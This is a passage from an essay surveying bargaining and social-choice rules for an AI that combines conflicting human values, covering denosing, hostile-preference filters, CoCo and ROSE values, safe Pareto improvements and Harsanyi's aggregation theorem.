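Denosing leaves people's preferences about their own experiences untouched, which gives a sadist a way around it. A critic imagined someone who wants to experience another person's suffering in every detail. An experience that detailed might contain a simulation of the victim, who would really suffer.

If the sadist may choose any experience, the first stage includes the simulated suffering, and the victim enters the second stage with no way to stop it. If the simulated victim instead counts as a stakeholder whose wishes are granted, the sadist's experience could become unbearable. In the critic's example, someone who wants to experience Hitler suffering instead experiences Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

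Kosoy replied that a rigorous version would treat the running of other people's minds as outside the scope of anyone's denosed preferences. Almost any experience would then satisfy a wish to watch someone suffer, because the operator could interpret almost anything as a simulation of that person. This would depend on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's unfinished theory of how an agent can reason about which computations the physical world is running. Kosoy admitted that the theory has a worse problem. In its current form, it can't represent a preference that some computation not run, such as a wish that a simulated mind not suffer.

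The critic wasn't sure that even a finished theory would be enough. The sadist could ask for strong evidence that the victim is really suffering, without mentioning simulations or source code. If the formalism couldn't express that wish, it might not be able to express harmless ones either, such as wanting to spend time with a real friend instead of a copy. The second stage could restore the harmless wishes, since it uses the original utilities.

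For obsessive hatreds, Kosoy suggested an "amplified" version of the operator that also maximises over y. The person's first-stage utility then depends only on their own experiences. A designer can't apply this to everyone, because nobody's preferences would be left to determine y. Someone must therefore choose who gets the stronger treatment, which brings back the question of where to draw the line.

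### Letting Steve decide which preferences about him count

Cederborg's proposal goes further by removing hostile preferences permanently. Under the modified rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the AI takes a preference about a person, Steve, into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same applies to everyone whose values the AI combines.

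Once the AI ignores the fanatics' wish for the maximum punishment, they can no longer threaten the heretics with it, so the heretics have no reason to accept a lesser one. If the fallback is a random dictator and 1% of people are hostile, those people get 1% of the resources, however bad the hell they would have liked to create.

Cederborg's rule addresses hostility, which is a special case of direct opposition and often the most dangerous one. It doesn't help A and B, whose preferences are about a square, not each other. Their dispute is still deadlocked, and neither has done anything to deserve losing a say.

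The rule's effect depends largely on how the AI interprets its terms. Some persecutors have sincerely believed that punishment would save a heretic's soul, and an AI would have to decide whether that counts as concern for the heretic's well-being. The approval condition on its own would exclude the persecutors' preference, but it would also exclude a mother's wish that her son stop drinking if he doesn't want her to have a say. Cederborg presents the rule as a starting point for many possible designs, and expects any common-sense reading to remove the threat of maximum punishment. That is plausible for preferences based on open hatred, but less clear for preferences that harm people as a side effect.

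A utility function also assigns a number to each whole outcome, so a designer can't cross out separate wishes as if they were items on a list. Removing Steve from the function means deciding what number each outcome would have had otherwise. Denosing uses a definite formula for this, while Cederborg leaves the question open.

### A separate world for everyone

If people could live entirely apart, an AI might not need to combine their values. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes that a very advanced AI give each person a simulated universe that adapts to their preferences. A's universe could have a monument in the square and B's could have an empty square, so both could have everything they want.

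That works only if A and B care about what they experience and not about the real square. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, doubts that people are like this. He argues that we want to actually achieve things and would not be content with an illusion of having done so, even if we couldn't tell the difference. Yampolskiy proposes making people forget that they live in a simulation, but they could still object beforehand.

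Yampolskiy says his plan is better for everyone except agents who want other people's worlds to go worse. These agents cause the worst problems for Nash bargaining, and they might also try to sabotage other universes or the machinery that runs them.

Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, tries to deal with hostile preferences through ground rules. Each person gets a separate utopia and an AI advocate to design it, and the rules forbid unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon. Cederborg replied with the case of Bob, who doesn't want to hurt anyone but insists that an ethical AI build his world, and who believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve.

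Bob's advocate is not allowed to torture anyone, and it may create only minds that enthusiastically agree to exist. It therefore designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become under other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents, and he suffers horribly because of the way his mind works. This breaks no rule, but it horrifies Steve, who regards OldSteve as a version of himself.

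Roko answered that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as capable as the advocates. But Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement, and the gap was in the rules themselves. Roko then suggested preventing Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists, but conceded that the advocate might still create someone very similar.

Another of Roko's suggestions would let anyone stop a computation by destroying as many of their own resources as it uses. Cederborg worked out that ten people with modest needs could then destroy nine tenths of their resources to wipe out nine others. A 55% majority could ruin everyone else by destroying 90% of all resources, half of them its own.

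Cederborg concludes that controlling which preferences an AI adopts is safer than restricting what it may do afterwards, because an AI that doesn't want to hurt Steve won't look for loopholes. This is a good argument against relying on ground rules alone. But Bob's case is also difficult for Cederborg's own rule, because Bob wants a certain kind of AI, and someone has to recognise that this is partly a preference about Steve.

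Roko admits having no fully satisfactory answer, but thinks separate worlds would turn most human conflict into a negotiation over resources. That would be a large improvement for people who mainly want good lives, because the Nash product works well for dividing resources.

### Reasons for discounting hostility

Philosophers have offered several reasons to ignore hostile preferences, and they don't all support the same filter. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi argues for excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilitarian sum. He had already replaced people's actual preferences with those they would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, but he accepted that some people would still be malicious. He argues that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.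 A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but his malicious preferences have no claim to be counted.

Contractualists don't start from goodwill, so they need a different reason to leave out or rewrite hostile preferences. They can argue that people would be unlikely to agree, under fair conditions, to a procedure that gives others more influence over them for wanting to hurt them.

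Ronald Dworkin would exclude more than malicious preferences. According to Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, he separates personal preferences, about what a person gets for themselves, from external preferences, about what other people get, and wants to count only the personal ones. A white applicant to a law school might favour excluding black applicants because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. If external preferences count too, how well someone does depends partly on how much other people like or respect them, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting.

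The effect is easy to reproduce with the Nash product. Ann and Ben divide a pie, each has a utility equal to their share, and the fallback is no pie. They get half each. Suppose Cal joins them. He doesn't eat pie, but he is fond of Ann, so his utility equals her share, x. The product becomes x²(1 − x), which is largest at x = 2/3. Ben's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because he has no friend like Cal. If Cal instead hated Ben and lost utility with every slice Ben ate, Cal could veto any division that gave Ben pie.

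The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them and so denies them equal respect. Chang agrees that counting such preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin also makes a better argument, that a theory which weighs everyone's preferences equally can't be neutral towards a Nazi's wish that Jews' preferences count for less. A designer who chose the Nash product because it treats people symmetrically has the same reason to reject that wish. But Chang points out that Dworkin's reasoning, taken strictly, excludes every political preference that conflicts with utilitarianism, including support for John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice.

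Some utilitarians would count every preference, including hostile ones. R. M. Hare argued that no real Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering involved. Chang replies that numbers matter as well as intensity, since the utilitarian sum favours persecution when there are enough persecutors and few enough victims. Giving hostile preferences less weight doesn't solve this, because enough persecutors can still tip the sum at any weight above zero. Chang therefore concludes that a liberal theory should exclude hostile preferences completely.

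Dworkin's distinction has a weakness that the critic of denosing found independently. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined what counts as a good that someone can enjoy. If satisfaction at another person's misery counts, every external preference becomes a personal one. In the same way, the sadist's wish to experience a victim's suffering becomes a personal preference.

### Deciding in advance

The main objection to all these filters is that bargaining was supposed to settle conflicts between values without anyone ruling on whose values are acceptable. A designer who deletes some preferences beforehand decides part of the conflict by fiat. Harsanyi himself noted that utilitarians had no clear formal criterion for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests, and said that a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major advance.

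Filtering requires a moral judgement, as the objection says, but so does leaving hostile preferences in. Under the worst-case point, a heretic had a 50% chance of being tormented, and a designer who calls that neutral has still decided that the wish to torment deserves half the weight. The objection is much stronger when a filter covers ordinary disagreements about how people should live as well as hatred.

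Filtering can also rule out deals that everyone wants. Bierbrauer discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which one person objects to what another reads. A liberal ignores the objection, but both people might be better off if the reader gave up the book in return for compensation. Chang proposes letting people waive their protection. Cederborg's approval condition allows something similar, and so does Kosoy's second stage, since the reader and the objector can both agree to the deal.

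When hostile preferences help set the fallback, victims must make concessions to the people who want to hurt them. If designers leave those preferences out of the fallback, someone who wants to control another person's life has to offer that person something in return. Designers can therefore remove the reward for hostility without banning every agreement that involves it.

Kind preferences are harder to protect, because the same filters often remove them. Dworkin counts a preference for other people's success as external, and by 1992 Harsanyi also wanted to exclude all external preferences from the social sum, not just malicious ones. Denosing works by supposing that each person's hopes about others have come true, so it treats someone who hopes others are happy exactly like someone who hopes they are miserable. Removing kind preferences does little harm when the people who would have benefited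 are stakeholders, because they can bargain for themselves.

Animals, future people and minds that an AI might create can't bargain for themselves. Kosoy would give a say only to people alive when the AI starts, and argues that future people will be treated well if existing people want them to be. The plan would forbid simulating existing people without their consent, but would let someone fill a private world with newly created people and dominate them. The welfare of those new people seems to belong to y. If it does, amplified denosing removes other people's concern for them, while ordinary denosing keeps it.

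The critic therefore worried that the amplified version, which would filter for people too willing to let the bargain fail, would catch fanatics but might also catch altruists who would rather have no future than one with immense suffering. Kosoy was content to apply the filter to people who would truly stick to the view that preventing suffering outweighs everything else. They would get their full preferences back in the second stage, but by then any cruelty in someone's private world would be part of the fallback, and that person would have to agree to give it up.

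Cederborg's rule restricts only preferences about people whose values the AI combines, so it restricts neither these altruists nor a sadist who wants to create new minds and hurt them. An altruist and the sadist would still bargain as equals over beings who have no say in the bargain, and they would be directly opposed if neither wanted anything else.

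## Separating conflict from cooperation

Filtering out hostile preferences does not change the dispute between A and B. Another approach is to settle the part of the problem where their interests conflict by relative strength, based on who would win a contest over the monument. A and B then share only what they could gain by working together.

### Choosing a threat

The idea goes back to *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), which extended the original bargaining model to cases where each side can make threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the Nash solution then divides the gains over that point. No outsider has to choose the disagreement point, because it results from a game in which each side tries to shift it in its own favor.

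A good threat hurts the other side more than it hurts the person making it. This is easiest to see when the two parties can pay each other. Let M be the most money they can make together, and let t₁ and t₂ be what they would get if both carried out their threats. The Nash solution splits the surplus equally, so party 1 receives

t₁ + (M − t₁ − t₂)/2 = M/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2.

The threats don't affect M, so party 1 wants t₁ − t₂ to be as large as possible and party 2 wants it to be as small as possible. The parties are therefore in pure conflict when they choose their threats, even if both have a lot to gain from cooperating.

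A and B have nothing else to bargain over, so their threats alone determine the outcome. Suppose each can campaign over the monument in one of two ways, and the chance that the town builds it depends on both choices.

| | B lobbies councillors | B holds a rally |
|---|---|---|
| A lobbies councillors | 80% | 40% |
| A holds a rally | 50% | 70% |

If A lobbies with probability 1/3 and rallies otherwise, the chance of a monument is 60% whatever B does. If B tosses a coin, the chance is 60% whatever A does. So A can guarantee 60% and B can stop A from getting more, which makes 60% the minimax value of their zero-sum game. In Nash's model, the threats lead to a 60% chance, and no alternative is better for both. The product of gains is still zero, but 60% is the only permitted chance, so there is no tie to break.

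The model requires a way to hold each side to its threat if talks fail, since carrying out a threat often hurts the party that made it. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply similar reasoning to indefinitely repeated games in which the parties can write contracts. They find that enforcement is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off version.

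### The cooperative-competitive value

When payments are possible, Nash's two stages reduce to one formula. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split every two-player game into a part where the players want the same thing and a part where they want opposite things. If x and y are the two payoffs at some combination of actions, then

x = (x + y)/2 + (x − y)/2 and y = (x + y)/2 − (x − y)/2.

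Player 1's payoff x is the average, (x + y)/2, plus the half-difference, (x − y)/2. Player 2's payoff y is the same average minus the half-difference. Both players therefore want the average to be as large as possible, while any change in the half-difference is a gain for one and an equal loss for the other. Let v be the minimax value of the game played for half-differences alone. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, gives player 1 the largest achievable average plus v, and player 2 the same average minus v. The players carry out only the cooperative part and calculate the competitive part to determine who pays whom.

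In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Seller 1 makes $3 per customer and seller 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| Seller 1, seller 2 | Profits | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
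| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

Left to themselves, both sellers go to the beach and earn $400 in total, although they could earn as much as $680, an average of $340 each. In the competitive game, seller 1 does better at the beach wherever seller 2 goes, and seller 2's best reply is to go there too, so v is $100. The CoCo value is therefore $340 + $100 = $440 for seller 1 and $340 − $100 = $240 for seller 2. Seller 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays $160 to seller 2, who goes to the airport. Without payments, the Nash solution from the same threats is a coin toss over who gets the beach, worth only $420 to seller 1 and $140 to seller 2.

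In the cooperative part, a directly opposed pair has nothing to gain. A's utility is m, the chance of a monument, and B's is 1 − m, so their average is ½ at every outcome and half the difference is m − ½. In the campaign game, v is 0.1, and the formula gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. This is again the minimax result, and the calculation never multiplies anything by zero. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, note that the formula gives the minimax result in every zero-sum game. A and B don't need to pay each other, because their total utility is the same at every outcome.

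Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions. Most are mild, such as requiring that the players get the largest total payoff available. The most important is that gaining an extra option never makes a player worse off. They argue that an arbiter should want this, since people who expect a penalty for revealing an option may hide one that would have helped everybody.

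With more than two people, the calculation has to cover every way of dividing them into two camps. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a formula that agrees with the CoCo value for two players. For each group, we calculate its members' total payoff minus everyone else's if the two camps fought. To find a person's value, we average these differences over the groups of each size that include that person, then average the results across sizes.

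This gets the donor's clinic funded. Suppose A, B and C all measure utility in the same money, B controls the square, and the donor still pays only to the extent that A and B compromise. Total utility is highest when a coin toss decides whether the monument is built and the donor funds the full clinic. The formula gives A ⅓, B 1⅓ and C ⅓, compared with 0, 1 and 0 if B leaves the square bare. C pays B two thirds of what the clinic is worth to C, A pays B a smaller amount, and each of the three gains ⅓. With the same fallback, the Nash product gave C nothing, because A and C could not pay B to agree.

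### What would count as a side payment

This assumes transferable utility, meaning the parties can transfer a resource that each values at a constant rate. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the CoCo value therefore applies only to people who can make binding deals with payments and who don't mind financial risk. Money is close enough to such a resource for hot-dog sellers, but an AI system would also have to combine people's moral and political values.

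Payments can make an enormous difference where they work. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing a pile of tokens. Its readers discuss a case with 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions ignore units, so both give each person 50 tokens, which leaves Alice with 50 cents. If Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice half the proceeds, each of them gets $500 million.

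Money can also end direct opposition. Suppose A would pay up to $300 for the monument, and B, who controls the square, would pay up to $100 to keep it bare. Under the CoCo value, the town builds the monument, A pays B $200, and both are $100 better off than with a bare square. Like the road through the park, money gives them a second issue on which they trade at different rates. But A may be willing to pay more only because A is richer. Measuring both sides in dollars makes the comparison between people that the product of gains was designed to avoid, and it favours the wealthy.

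Some people would also refuse the money, as Gregg and Jeff would if offered payment to spare heretics. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests trading influence instead. It draws on a design by the AI researcher Andrew Critch for a system that serves several people and gives more weight over time to those whose beliefs predict events better. If stakeholders could also transfer weight to each other, B might give up the bare square in return for more say in later decisions. This could work for people with many concerns, but extra weight has no value to someone who cares only about the square.

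One reader of that essay objected that the real world has no outside controller to enforce a fair division of the largest total. An AI that acts for both A and B could be such a controller, so the objection is weaker here than for independent parties.

### Paying people not to do harm

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the CoCo value rewards anyone who finds a new way to hurt people. For example, one party might gain the power to do something that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Half the difference between their payoffs then rises by $500, so the first party can demand $500 for not using that power. The payment grows with the harm the first party could do, even if it never does any.

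Diffractor attributes the problem to the condition that gaining an option never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of the driver, a sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel gives the driver a new option, but the opponent can now insist that the driver swerve some of the time. A reasonable rule may therefore leave people worse off for having more options, and without this condition, the proof that the CoCo value is the only acceptable rule fails.

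One remedy is to consider only the fallback plans that a party would want to follow if talks failed. One reader replied that someone able to commit in advance could still make a credible threat, as when a driver in a game of chicken commits to driving straight. Another reader doubted that there was anything to fix, arguing that threats look ugly partly because of empathy, which belongs in people's utility functions anyway, and partly because morality is itself an existing bargain that nobody wants to reopen. This may be true of most people, but the stakeholders who cause the trouble have little empathy for their victims and no interest in the existing bargain.

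Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the imagined procedure, one party, chosen at random, moves first, knowing the other will reply in its own interest. The first mover may compensate the second for a reply it prefers, but only for what the second would lose by giving it. The second mover then proposes the best arrangement overall, leaves the first mover's payoff unchanged and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average of the results over both orders.

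In the hot-dog game, if seller 1 moves first and commits to the beach, seller 2 would make $100 by going there too and $80 at the airport. Seller 1 pays seller 2 $20 to go to the airport, which leaves seller 1 with $580 and seller 2 with $100. If seller 2 moves first and commits to the beach, seller 1 would follow and make $300. Seller 2 can pay seller 1 $60 to go to the airport instead, which leaves seller 2 with $140. Seller 1 then proposes the more profitable arrangement, with seller 1 at the beach and seller 2 at the airport, guarantees seller 2 the same $140, and keeps $540. Averaged over the two cases, seller 1 gets $560 and seller 2 gets $120.

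The table compares the two values in this game and in three simpler ones, where party 2 can only pay. The last game comes from Kalai and Kalai.

| Situation | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog sellers | 440, 240 | 560, 120 |
| Party 1 can cost party 2 $1,000 and gain nothing | 500, −500 | 0, 0 |
| Party 1 can cost party 2 $100 and gain $10 | 55, −55 | 10, −10 |
| Party 1 can give party 2 $101 at a cost of $1 | 50, 50 | 0, 100 |

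Under ROSE, a threatener gains no more from a threat than it would gain by carrying it out. It gains nothing from a weapon that lowers the victim's payoff equally at every outcome, because the weapon reduces the two parties' joint payoff by as much as it reduces what the victim could get by refusing. A hostile group that would be just as happy with harmless control of all resources therefore gains nothing from the severity of the hell it would create, unlike under the Nash product with a random-dictator fallback.

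The last row shows a drawback of this protection. Someone who spends $1 to do a favour worth $101 gets the $1 back but makes no profit. One reader asked how a baker could earn a living if customers need pay only a cent for a loaf that the baker would otherwise throw away. To do so, the baker would have to agree on a price before baking.

The protection does not stop a party from preparing a threat that makes every reply except surrender bad for the other side. Such conditional threats do benefit the threatener, but they never bring it more than the most it could get without being paid. Diffractor suspects that if both sides became expert at making such threats, the result would approach that of the random dictator, where each side has an even chance of total victory.

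Where payments are impossible, ROSE uses the rate at which the Pareto frontier lets the parties trade utility. Let M₁ and M₂ be the most that each could ask for without pushing the other below the disagreement point, and let a₁ and a₂ be the weights that make small trades along the frontier come out even. A ROSE solution is an outcome on the frontier where

a₁(M₁ − u₁) = a₂(M₂ − u₂),

so both parties fall equally short of their best. The disagreement point matters only through M₁ and M₂. With everyone dying as the fallback, ROSE gives A and B a coin toss however much each of them minds death, because that doesn't change the most they could ask for.

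But several outcomes can meet the condition. In the earlier feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and disagreement at (0, 0), ROSE allows the Nash solution of (0.75, 0.75) as well as (0.5, 0.83) and (0.83, 0.5). Both parties do at least as well under any of these as under a random dictator, but they have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor suggests further rounds of bargaining that raise the fallback each time, but has not proved that this works. No one has shown that a ROSE solution always exists without payments, either.

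ROSE and CoCo give the same result for a purely opposed pair, such as A and B in the campaign game. Both guarantee each party at least what it could secure alone, and in a zero-sum game those amounts add up to the total payoff. So ROSE limits how much of a cooperative surplus a party can gain by making threats, but it doesn't protect the weaker side when there is no surplus.

### Threats by groups

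*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends the Nash solution to cases where people can also walk away as a group. A group blocks an agreement if it could leave and make all its members better off. Among the agreements that no group would block, the rule chooses the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains over their individual disagreement payoffs. What a group could get by leaving limits which agreements are possible, but the rule doesn't subtract it from anyone's payoff when calculating gains.

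For example, suppose A, B and C can make 12 together, nobody can make anything alone, and A and B are the only pair that can do business. The table compares Vohra and Ray's rule with the CoCo value for three people.

| What A and B can make without C | Vohra and Ray (A, B, C) | CoCo value (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 2 |
| 10 | 5, 5, 2 | 5.67, 5.67, 0.67 |

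When A and B can make 6 on their own, they have no reason to leave the three-way agreement, which already gives them 8. Under Vohra and Ray's rule, their alternative doesn't affect the split until it would be worth taking, but the CoCo value reduces C's share even before then.

Even when everyone can sign binding contracts and make payments, full agreement can fail because it must give every group at least as much as the group could get by leaving. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three countries share the benefits of reducing pollution, but each bears the cost of its own efforts. If the countries are identical and all cooperate, each gets 3.46. If one leaves, the other two still find it worthwhile to cooperate and get 2.89 each, while the country that left benefits from their work and gets 3.50. No division of the three-way total gives every country as much as it would get by leaving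 alone. A designer who offers everyone at least as much as they would have in a world without the AI could run into the same problem, since a country deciding whether to join may expect the others to build the AI anyway.

Vohra and Ray assume that some agreement gives every individual a gain, so their rule doesn't settle direct opposition between individuals.

### Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

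Negotiators might not use any of these rules. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers two AI systems that can make binding commitments and may each lock in a demand before learning what the other has done. If one demands 50% of a resource and the other demands 70%, they can't both succeed, so each follows its plan for that case, which may be conflict. DiGiovanni deliberately doesn't assume that the systems share an idea of fairness or predict each other correctly.

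The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, favours a precaution called a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In one version, they agree to bargain as before, but to simulate any fight that results and honour the outcome. Suppose campaigning over the monument lowers A's and B's utility by 0.1 each. A real campaign gives them 0.5 and 0.3 on average, while a simulated one gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The loss from campaigning is the one thing that both want to avoid, so even A and B can gain from such an agreement.

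Another version is a surrogate goal. Before negotiating, a party designs its AI representative to care slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the deletion of a worthless file, than about protecting what the party really values. Anyone who wants to pressure the representative will then threaten to delete the file. If the representative makes the same concessions as it would have without the surrogate goal, and the other side still carries out its threat, the party loses nothing it values.

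These changes leave each side's bargaining strength as it was, so the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. But people who expect failure to be harmless may demand more. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, others have reason to join only if joining won't prompt higher demands, and the existing proofs assume that each side can check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. Two parties might also prefer different improvements and fight over which to adopt. Developers could accidentally rule out the option. If they forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human is available.

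### Whether strength should count

Safe Pareto improvements make fights less damaging without changing who wins. An agreement between countries or companies that could fight may not last if it ignores their strength. Kalai and Kalai also see a place for strength in arbitration, where an impartial arbiter can consider each side's strategic position without rewarding skill at haggling.

The case is weaker for an AI system that will itself decide whether the monument is built. A and B won't be campaigning, so the designer has to invent the contest that determines the result. The chance of a monument is 60% if the designer counts only lawful campaigning, zero if the designer counts B's control of the square, and 100% if A could bribe the whole council and the designer counts that too. In a purely opposed case, the value of the game is the outcome, so choosing the game settles the dispute, just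 as choosing the disagreement point settled it under the product of gains.

Counting strength also encourages people to acquire it before the AI is built, and it gives the worst results where the stakes are highest. If a fanatic wants only that a heretic suffer, and is strong enough to make it happen, the value of their game is the outcome in which the heretic suffers. The worst-case point at least gave the heretic a 50% chance of escape.

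Vohra and Ray give strength a more limited role. When utility is transferable, their equal-weight solution fits what they call a pragmatic ethic, which makes people's total payoffs as equal as possible without causing anyone to walk away. They credit a 1989 experimental study of bargaining by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton with the argument that an outside option should matter only when it is better than the deal on offer. Under this rule, a group would gain nothing extra by merely threatening to be unpleasant, but if it could block the AI, it would receive just enough to accept it.

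This seems the most defensible way to count strength, because it rewards stakeholders only for cooperation that the designer needs. If neither A nor B could stop the AI from being deployed, the designer would have no reason to favour either of them for being stronger. The designer could toss a coin, or ask how much the monument matters to each.

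## Adding utilities instead of multiplying gains

A utilitarian would first ask how much the monument matters to each person. Adding utilities does not require a disagreement point, so nobody has to invent a contest between A and B or imagine what would happen if they failed to agree.

### Opposed stakeholders cancel out

In the monument example, A's utility is m, B's is 1 − m and C's is h. If their weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the total is

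w₁m + w₂(1 − m) + w₃h = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂)m + w₃h.

When A and B have equal weights, the term containing m disappears, because whatever A gains from a higher chance of a monument, B loses. Only the clinic can change the total. If the clinic has its own budget, C gets the full clinic. If the donor pays only for a compromise, C still gets the full clinic, but this requires m = ½, so the town tosses a coin over the monument. The result is the same whether or not the square is bare today, because B has no veto.

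Adding utilities also prevents small shared interests from taking too much, such as the clean square that could take two thirds of the clinic's budget when gains are multiplied. If a clean square is worth e to each of A and B, moving the whole budget to cleaning raises their combined utility by 2e and lowers C's by 1, so the clinic keeps its whole budget unless e is above ½.

If C also wants the monument, even slightly, the town builds it for certain. Multiplying gains let C's wishes shift the chance by only one part in 80,000 when A and B were almost directly opposed. Some people will find it odd that C's slight preference settles a question that matters enormously to A and B. Utilitarians reply that A's and B's interests balance exactly, so C's preference is the only reason left to choose either option.

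When utilities are added, no small group can block everyone else. Gregg and Jeff ruled out every improvement when the fallback was a world without the AI, but here their utilities would be only two terms in a sum over billions of people. If everyone cares about survival to a similar degree, the equally weighted sum also gives extinction no chance when one person in ten thousand prefers it, whereas multiplying gains over the worst-case point gives it some chance.

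### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for adding utilities, as opposed to combining them in some other way, is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions.
- The group's preferences meet them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

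It follows that the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first of two coin-flip lotteries, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

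Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so the third premise makes the lotteries equally good. If we set the value of two coconuts to zero, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob must therefore be worth as much together as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group must agree with Ann, so the apple's value to the group is a fixed multiple of its value to her. The same goes for Bob and his strawberry. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

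People who work on AI have used this argument. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify training language models on the sum of their users' utilities, but acknowledges that these utilities are defined over definite outcomes, while the theorem requires utilities over lotteries. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay about Yudkowsky's proposal, warns that an AI that combines preferences in any way other than summing utilities may make a choice that is bad for everyone in the population.

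The theorem proves less when stakeholders are directly opposed. The fruit argument relies on an outcome in which Ann and Bob both get what they like, and no outcome does that for A and B. If they are the only people in the town, no lottery is better for both of them, so the third premise never favours either side. The group could want the monument, oppose it or not care, and each attitude could be represented by a weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds when outcomes can't be freely combined, but that the weights may no longer be unique. For A and B, only the difference between their weights matters. Making the weights equal, so that A and B cancel out, requires a further assumption about impartiality.

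Sen objected that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, because von Neumann-Morgenstern utility need not measure well-being. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have 3.16. Adding utilities would favour the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk put it, the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality, so the more cautious people should be about gambling with their own well-being, the more priority the sum gives to the worse off.

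In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply to Sen by starting with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options. They show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of the same sum. This result helps people who already believe well-being can be added up, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that the initial ranking makes sense.

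### The larger side takes everything

Suppose sixty people want the monument, forty want the square left bare, and everyone has the same stake and weight. If m is the chance that the monument is built, the total utility is 60m + 40(1 − m), which is highest at m = 1. The forty lose completely, whereas Nash bargaining from the worst-case point would give them a 40% chance of winning. If eleven of the sixty changed their minds, the monument would go from certain to impossible. With fifty on each side, every value of m gives the same total. No choice of weights makes a 60:40 lottery, or any other intermediate chance, the single best outcome, because the total changes at a constant rate as m rises.

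Adding utilities can also let a lopsided dispute deprive other people of something they need. Suppose sixty people want the monument and forty oppose it, with the donor's clinic also at stake. A coin toss over the monument and a full clinic give a total of 50 plus the number of people who want the clinic, while a certain monument and no clinic give 60. The clinic therefore opens only if more than ten people want it. If C is the only one who does, C gets nothing, whereas maximizing the product of gains measured from the worst-case point would give C 81% of the clinic.

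Adding utilities differs from majority rule because it counts how much people care about each issue. If each of the sixty supporters puts 0.2 of their total weight on the monument and each of the forty opponents puts 0.8 on it, the two sides' stakes add up to 12 and 32, and the monument isn't built. The forty would lose on other issues where the sixty cared more. A minority can therefore do well if its priorities are unusual, but it will lose on every issue if it gives the issues the same weights as the majority and takes the opposite side on each.

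### Where the units come from

The reply depends on 0.2 for one person and 0.8 for another being on the same scale, but their preferences don't determine a common scale. If we multiply A's utility by 1.01, A's preferences stay the same, but adding utilities now selects the monument for certain instead of producing a tie. So when stakeholders are directly opposed, the choice of units settles the dispute, much as the choice of disagreement point did when we multiplied gains.

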